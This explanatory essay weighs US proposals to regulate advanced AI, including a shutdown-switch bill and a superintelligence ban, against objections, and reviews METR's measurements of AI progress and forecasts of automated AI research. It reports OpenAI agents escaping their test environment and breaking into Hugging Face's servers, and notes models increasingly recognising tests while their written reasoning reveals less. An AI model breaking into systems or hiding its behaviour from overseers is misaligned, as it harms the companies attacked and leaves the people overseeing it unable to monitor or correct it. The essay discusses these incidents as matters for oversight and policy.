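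The House bill would be fairly quick for a regulation. With three months for the rules and perhaps six for companies to comply, Congress could start at the end of 2027. The secretary's power to issue orders doesn't depend on those rules and would apparently exist from the day the bill became law, although a company might not yet have a working shutdown switch. Oddly, the rule requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down is due within 90 days, but the government's voluntary standards for how to do it are not due until day 180.

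Hinton thinks the danger begins when a company first runs a model, and only the Sanders–Casar bill clearly applies at that stage. Kennedy described a requirement on models for sale, and the House bill excludes testing. A duty of care could cover internal use if the senators wrote it that way. Requiring approval before release would not cover internal use unless the rule also copied the earlier stage of drug law.

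The ban would address Hinton's warning most directly, but only if its definitions work and other countries agree to something similar. A kill switch would address it only as long as people can still use the switch. Several supporters of the House bill saw it as a start. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on superintelligence. Tegmark's own institute also backed it. A shutdown law would not prevent a later Congress from adding an approval system or a ban, and a reliable switch would be useful under any of these rules.

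## The case against legislating now

Opponents of new AI laws in September 2026 disagreed about whether Hinton was right about the danger. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) compared the fear to panic over Covid. *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, grouped it with failed predictions such as the Mayan calendar's supposed end of the world in 2012. That record is a fair reason to begin as a sceptic, but it can't settle much, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction. The fear of AI also has some evidence behind it that the Mayan prediction lacked, since AI systems have broken into servers.

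Other opponents took the danger more seriously but objected to the remedies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but told Roll Call that regulation should start with the industry. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, opposed a ban and preferred regulation and better security. Rand Paul was in between. He blocked Kennedy's bill but wanted a committee to study superintelligence. Proof that AI was improving faster than expected might change Trump's mind, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks a particular law would not work.

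### Paul: Congress doesn't know enough

Paul's case was broader than his example about doctors. "AI is going to be throughout the economy and so many facets," he said. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines as well as medical software, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Fox News, he told reporters that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to structure regulation. In its Turkish-language report *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Anadolu Agency also described his fear that acting before anyone understands the technology could kill innovation.

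Paul had argued this way before. In *Floor Speech* (2024), he called the Kids Online Safety Act a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences". The bill would give internet platforms a duty of care over harms such as anxiety and eating disorders, and Paul thought it would end up suppressing speech. He would probably distrust a duty of care for AI developers for similar reasons. But he doesn't oppose every AI rule. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) reported that he opposed a federal plan to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

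The best evidence for Paul's worry came later, from the text of the Sanders–Casar bill. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which supports the strict reading of the bill that would outlaw most of those models. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, which generally means knowingly taking a serious risk of breaking the law.

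Sanders and Casar want a pause, so covering today's frontier models is arguably their aim. Banning possession so broadly is harder to defend, because the ban could apply to people who had merely downloaded a model.

Supporters of legislation can answer many of these objections by drafting the law better, for example by using thresholds like those in the House kill switch bill or having the law expire after three years unless Congress renews it. Congress has also had time to learn. As Fox News noted, Chuck Schumer brought senators and technology executives together to plan for AI three years earlier, and no law on AI development followed. The remaining dispute is whether it would be worse to pass a bad law, which Congress can repeal but often doesn't, or to risk an irreversible loss of control over AI.

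### Whether reporting and audits would supply the facts

If Congress lacks facts, it could start by requiring companies to provide them. Two bipartisan bills would do some of this, according to Roll Call. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and state in them whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it".

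A published framework describes what a company intends to do. Congress would need incident reports and inspectors with access to the records to find out what the company's agents have done. Even a study committee like Paul's would depend on what companies chose to disclose unless it had the power to demand documents.

Audits have limits too. Suppose inspectors check *n* randomly chosen agent jobs and find no serious incident. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is

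(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a clean sample of a million jobs shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three per million. At a company that runs 10 million jobs a day, that still allows up to 30 serious incidents daily. The inspectors also have to recognise an incident when they see one, which is difficult if the agents hide it.

Tosin Akintola's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (Reason, 2026) doubts that inspectors could be neutral. Amodei models his evaluators inside AI companies on bank examiners, who work for federal bodies. Akintola found it hard to imagine an independent agency in the current political climate. This worry is reasonable about anyone who can order a shutdown, but it matters less for people who only collect facts, particularly if several organisations can check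 the same records.

Reporting and audits would give Congress the facts about current models that Paul says it lacks, but they would not establish whether a future superintelligence would try to take control or how a given rule would affect the economy. A senator who insists on knowing those things before legislating could wait indefinitely.

### Trump and Johnson: existing powers are enough

Besides calling AI risks a "hoax", Trump wrote that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He later named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The government had temporarily banned an advanced Anthropic model (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026), which gave his claim about existing power some support.

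But prosecutors mostly act after the damage is done. The main federal hacking law also may not cover this case, because it punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to enter Hugging Face. Trump claims that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but his term ends in January 2029, and even people who trust his judgement completely might want rules that last longer.

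House Speaker Mike Johnson was less dismissive. He thought the talk of extinction was overstated, but Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* that he wanted solutions. He told Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and said of any action, "It's got to be done right." He preferred to let the companies set the pace, saying, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Stan (2026) reported in *'I hope it's voluntary'* that on 29 September, hours before companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Johnson still hoped any guardrails would be voluntary.

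But a company may not want to slow down alone, and rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Johnson's preference might therefore require Congress to pass a law, if only to let companies cooperate on safety.

### The benefits that delay would cost

Reason's *AI could make our lives better* (2026), by the broadcaster John Stossel, argues for innovation. In it, the writer Alex Epstein accuses the anti-AI movement of denying AI's huge benefits and exaggerating its hazards. He mentions teachers who spend half their time grading and nurses who fill in forms, work that AI could do. Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at R Street, says history shows that technology "has been a friend of humanity".

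Delaying AI could lead to deaths as well as paperwork. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, a one-year pause that put this off by a year would result in about a million more deaths. About eight billion people are alive now, so counting only them, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000.

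Anyone near Hinton's estimate of the risk will think a pause could lower the chance of extinction by the required 1 in 8,000. But nobody can measure so small a change, and almost any restriction would qualify if its supporters could simply assert it. Opponents can also reply that a pause in one country might not lower the risk at all. Rules about reporting or shutdown would delay medical progress very little, so the benefits of AI are mainly an argument against a pause or a slow approval process.

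### Competition with China

Johnson opposed a moratorium mainly because "we will lose our edge to China". Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes him saying that this would have serious security implications "for every American family". Trump also presented AI as a contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Thierer's argument was about values. He told Stossel that if American companies stop, "the Chinese are there waiting", with censorship and surveillance built into their systems.

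The longer a law would delay American companies, the more this counts against it. If they are eight months ahead, for example, and Congress stops them for a year while Chinese companies continue at the same pace, the Chinese companies end up four months ahead. If a reporting rule delays them by two weeks, they are still seven and a half months ahead. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and his argument is strong against one that binds only Americans but weak against most other proposals.

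Amodei accepted much of the argument about China but still wanted to slow down. Yildirim reported that Amodei would not slow down so much that the United States fell behind. He also wanted to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If these measures lengthened the American lead from eight months to fourteen, American companies could spend six months on safety and still have an eight-month lead. Whether export controls work that well is uncertain.

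More fundamentally, Hinton's supporters reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. That holds only if the system would be uncontrollable. Being first to build a very capable AI that people can control could matter a great deal, so the two sides are partly repeating their disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

### Whether a US law must wait for Beijing

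Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, several people wanted the two to reach a deal on AI. Sanders urged them to negotiate a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* (2026). Amodei proposed that both countries test models before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, perhaps through a global standards body. Altman said the two presidents would deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement. Johnson expected them to "make commitments to one another" but rejected a transnational regulator.

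The summit produced much less than that. The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a new forum would meet by November. The forum concerns AI in general, despite its name. Mills writes, more cautiously, that the two sides had agreed to discuss a channel, and reports Trump saying he would leave regulation "exactly where it is".

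Xi did call for AI to stay "under human control", but Chinese officials may not mean what Hinton means. They had dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. The minister of state security had just warned about foreign powers using AI to threaten China's social order, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report. A government worried about that could want to control AI tightly at home and still build it as fast as possible.

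Verification is the hardest part of any agreement. Amodei admitted that either side might have "secret models which they don't test but may deploy in secret." A permanent ban is probably worth little without a way to verify compliance, and its supporters need Beijing's cooperation more than anyone else does.

Most other rules don't have to wait for an agreement with China. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems from inside an American company, and a treaty with China would not have stopped them. Domestic rules could also make an agreement easier to reach, because a government that can't inspect its own laboratories has little to offer in return for inspecting another country's. Congress could pass stricter limits that took effect only once China had adopted similar ones.

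### Who gains from the warnings

Critics of the industry make two accusations. The first is that the alarm is manufactured. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to the growing competitive threat that open-source AI poses to the companies issuing the warnings. The second accusation is that the proposed rules would protect large companies from smaller ones, even if the warnings are sincere.

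Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies are asking for rules to make money, or with the claim that the rules would entrench them. Companies would have little financial reason to ask for rules that would ruin them, and critics can't consistently believe that the same rule would both ruin the companies and entrench them.

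The first accusation is weak. Reason's *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), itself sceptical of AI doom, rejects it and warns fellow sceptics against paranoia and bad faith. Hinton has no employer in the industry, and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, reported it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Akintola's challenge is harder to dismiss. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why executives who want to slow down don't do so. Competition explains why they might not, but it doesn't show that the rules they ask for are the ones the public needs.

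The second accusation is stronger because many compliance costs are fixed. If an audit programme costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of sales for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. A revenue threshold like the House bill's would spare the smaller company. Who sets the standard is still in dispute. If Congress adopts the largest developers' existing practices, it will impose little on them and a lot on anyone trying to catch up.

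Some people who share Hinton's fears oppose such a law for a different reason. Yildirim mentions experts who think weak AI regulation could be worse than none. A company that complied with an easy rule could claim to be safe, and lawmakers could claim to have dealt with the problem.

### Harms that already exist

When Tegmark's institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that AI's harms were already "real and present". They pointed to exploited workers, data taken from people, a flood of synthetic media and power concentrated in a few companies. They thought regulators should deal with what companies were doing to people now instead of an imagined superintelligence. By September 2026, critics were also complaining about AI's effects on warfare, jobs and electricity bills.

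The argument is partly about the Senate's limited time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call he didn't expect an AI measure to get a vote in the September session, given the short timetable and other priorities. If the Senate can pass only one AI law in a year, a law about catastrophic risk may displace one that would help people who have already been hurt.

Yet the other laws may be stalled for reasons other than a shortage of time. Charles (2026) reported in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* that in October Paul also blocked an attempt to rush the Kids Online Safety Act through the Senate. That bill had support from both parties and addresses harms to children now, but it met the same obstacle as Kennedy's. Some measures would also serve both causes. Inspectors with access to a company's incident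 records could find both an agent that breaks into computers and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, provided the law required them to look for both.

The two causes conflict most directly over state law. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would override state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for its federal safety rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak. Someone who fears extinction might accept that exchange, but it could cost others a state law that protects them from a present harm, depending on whether a court decides that the law regulates how companies develop AI or how people use it.

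## Whether AI is advancing fast enough for a year to matter

Waiting for a study committee like the one Rand Paul wanted would do little harm if AI in late 2027 were much like AI in late 2026, but far more if AI improved greatly while the committee met. The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, one of the two nonprofits that examined the Hugging Face break-in. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

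### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

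*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *k*.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also compares them with somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time, so the agent would look less impressive by comparison.

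### Ten times longer in a year

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks. By mid-September 2027, a year after Hinton's remark, it would be about 180 hours.

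The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three other estimates, depending on where the trend starts:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where 27 hours would be after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January estimate | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 100 hours |
| Since 2023, January estimate | 131 days | 7 times | About 190 hours |
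| November estimate | About 110 days | 10 times | About 270 hours |
| Since 2024, January estimate | 89 days | 17 times | About 460 hours |

Even on the slowest of these trends, models in late 2027 would complete half of the tasks that take a person two and a half weeks.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised its task list in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

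These problems affect the estimated horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. However, a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At METR's pace, a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress.

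A more basic problem is that a task ten times as long may not be ten times as hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore took less improvement in AI than it seemed to. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this problem explains little of the growth since 2025. This relationship may not hold for tasks that last weeks.

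The pace could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a small part of its budget, but it can't keep doing so once that part is large. METR's November estimate of about tenfold growth a year shows no sign of a slowdown by then.

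Ajeya Cotra, who spoke at the Senate briefing and works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR then estimated one new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks. Her March reassessment may have been too strong a reaction to one noisy measurement.

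### What the time horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is not very reliable. If *k* in the formula is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, 90% on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to 16 minutes. After a year of tenfold growth, the 99% horizon would still be under three hours. METR hasn't measured horizons at 99% because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

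On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate only from about a half to about two-thirds, and someone would have to identify which attempts had worked.

Checking a model's output is easy in programming, where a computer can run the tests, and much harder in most other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But over a year, METR's rating for the best models on evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline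 above the bar".

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models processed images poorly.

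A longer horizon also doesn't by itself mean loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July with horizons far below 270 hours, and a model that could do seven weeks of work might still stop when told to. Longer tasks do give a model more time between human checks, but control depends a lot on whether people can tell what the model is doing. Kokotajlo told senators that this was getting harder because models increasingly recognise tests and their written reasoning is becoming less revealing.

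METR treats speed and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably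 wouldn't speed up as much as such figures suggest, since research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose what to work on and which results to believe.

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

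METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is a striking result, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. In the public part, the acceleration was a less dramatic 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

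Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. She hadn't taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI improves through larger training runs and through better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If each source used to provide half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.
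2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done. To go three times as fast, a company needs nine times as much work from the same people.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.

After allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimated that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Staff informally estimated about twelve times. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

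The estimate depends on a simple model of research, and the staff figure only weakly supports it because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Still, Hinton's main factual premise looks stronger than it did in September. AI is helping with research at the leading companies, and at one of them it has probably raised the overall pace.

### What could slow the feedback loop

Cotra estimates that a tenfold boost to researchers only doubles the rate of progress. Under the square-root rule, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress again would take another fourfold increase in their work, and more as ideas get harder to find.

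Companies could devote more of their computing power to experiments, but only up to a point. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic already use about half of theirs for AI research and development. If all of that half went to experiments, adding the other half would double the computing power available for them. That one-time increase would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast, but leave no computing power to serve customers. Kokotajlo wants the government to use this bottleneck deliberately, for example by cutting the research share to 10%. By the same rule, that would slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

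Thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. Researchers can learn a good deal from smaller experiments, but they can't be sure that an idea that works in a small model will work in a large one.

Judgement may be the most important bottleneck, because people still do that part of research and models are weakest at it. Owen answered "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. If agents can run ten times as many experiments but people can make sense of only twice as many, most of the additional results will wait to be interpreted. But a company might get by with mediocre judgement if experiments became cheap enough for it to try almost everything.

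According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR looked for them or what it would have counted as one. Bottlenecks could also appear at ten times the old speed even if there are none at twice that speed.

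### The case that progress is slower than it looks

The most detailed recent objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. For 1 September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. That works out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. (The 26.7 hours comes from a different index and is not METR's own 27-hour result.)

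Naam used a stricter standard of 80% success. Some requests from staff may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, and if these made up more than a fifth of requests at every length, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. Agents with a 12-minute horizon can still do days of useful work, because a researcher can run many of them at once and throw away the failures.

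If Naam's 133-fold gap is real, closing it would take about seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's pace of one every 3.6 months and about four years at the older pace of one every seven months. The gap alone would therefore turn a forecast of one year into three or five, not several decades. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is stronger evidence against short forecasts. Four months is a short period, but if the difference continues, a doubling time of 3.6 months is too short for real research.

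Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to find uses for an invention, make it reliable and reorganise their work around it. They also distinguish between what an AI can do and the power people give it, and they think people will keep a good deal of control over that power. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he wasn't surprised models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

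This argument is a good explanation of why Hinton was wrong about radiologists and a strong reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change across the whole economy. It is weaker against his worry about AI research, because an AI company doesn't have to persuade hospitals or satisfy a regulator before it uses a new model in its own research. The summer's incidents also happened inside a company that had given its agents a lot of freedom quite early. For Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to apply to AI research, the slow parts of that research, such as judgement and experiments, would have to stay slow.

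### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters who seem to disagree by twenty years are often forecasting different things. Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance by the end of 2028, for instance, was only for automated AI research. After METR's study of Anthropic, he and five colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

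Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in November. Legg uses that term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AI to meet a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave much later dates. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

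| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September | AI does the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI, September | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Company goal for March 2028 |
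| Legg, November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

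The long forecasts are for a very demanding milestone, since one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. AI could automate AI research long before it beat the best therapists, trial lawyers and diplomats. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents and METR's findings about Anthropic. Its medians are therefore weak evidence against automated research in 2028, though they suggest that many informed people expect some kinds of work to remain hard to automate for a long time.

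The short forecasts have problems too. Legg, Hassabis and OpenAI benefit if people believe their products will soon be extraordinary. Kokotajlo's group doesn't sell AI, but its estimates change quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, they thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That change came largely from a single study of one company, whose best evidence they couldn't see.

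### One year, a few years or no date

The evidence best supports an estimate of a few years until AI research is fully automated, with a real chance that it takes only about one. Horizons have grown quickly by every version of METR's measure, and AI has probably begun to speed up its own development. But full automation within a year would require either that models become good at choosing and judging research, at which they were still borderline at best in November, or that companies find they can do without good judgement.

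None of these forecasts gives a date for loss of control. How soon it might follow automated research depends on whether companies can still monitor and correct the models doing the research. Nobody has a trend line like METR's for that ability.

A year can still matter despite this uncertainty. If research becomes automated at the end of 2028 and control becomes difficult soon afterwards, Hinton's year is about right for a law with a 15-month lead time. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Congress may already have been late when Hinton spoke. If Naam is right about real-world work, Congress probably has several more years. The evidence doesn't yet show which case is right, so "maybe a year" is a reasonable deadline for anyone who wants to be ready for the earlier cases, but it isn't a forecast based on measurement.

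## Whether Congress could act within a year, and what had happened by December

The example in which Congress could start as late as September 2027 allows three months to pass a law, six for an agency to write the rules and six for companies to comply. All three periods are optimistic for a federal law, though not unprecedented.

### From a bill to a binding rule

A bill normally starts in a committee. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair largely decides whether to hold a markup, and most bills never get one.

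In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but ending debate on it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Even with 60 votes, one opponent can slow the process. Supporters have to file a motion to end debate, wait a day, win the vote and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. They may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it, which can take a week or more. The Senate had about eight working weeks left in 2026 when Hinton spoke. Senators kept trying to pass bills by unanimous consent because it avoids this procedure.

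The House moves faster because its majority can set a time limit on debate. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the law needs detailed rules, an agency usually publishes a draft, collects comments and issues a final version, a process that often takes more than a year. Congress can set a shorter deadline, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act proposed.

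This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, 109 days after Hinton spoke, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committees and both chambers have to start again.

### How long technology laws have taken

| Law | Introduced | Became law | Took effect | Time from introduction to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | December 1945 | August 1946 | January 1947 | About 12 months |
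| TikTok sale-or-ban law | March 2024 | April 2024 | January 2025 | About 10 months |
| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 for platforms | 23 months |
| Kids Online Safety Act | February 2022 | Not by October 2026 | – | – |

Congress has built a regulator for a frightening new technology in about the time Hinton gave it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian commission to control nuclear technology, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. But the government already owned the bombs and the factories, and no company stood to lose a product.

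The TikTok law took 50 days from introduction to signature. It had a single, foreign-owned target and was part of a foreign aid package that Congress badly wanted to pass. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it, which shows that a law can take effect and still change little.

The Take It Down Act may be the closest comparison, because Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it together. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024, but the bill lapsed because the House didn't vote in time. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and it became law in May, giving platforms a year to comply. Although the bill was popular and had almost no open opponents, platforms didn't have to comply until nearly two years after it was first introduced.

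The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and it still wasn't law more than two years later. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton that AI could go the same way as social media. Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation, and left the platforms mostly to judges and juries.

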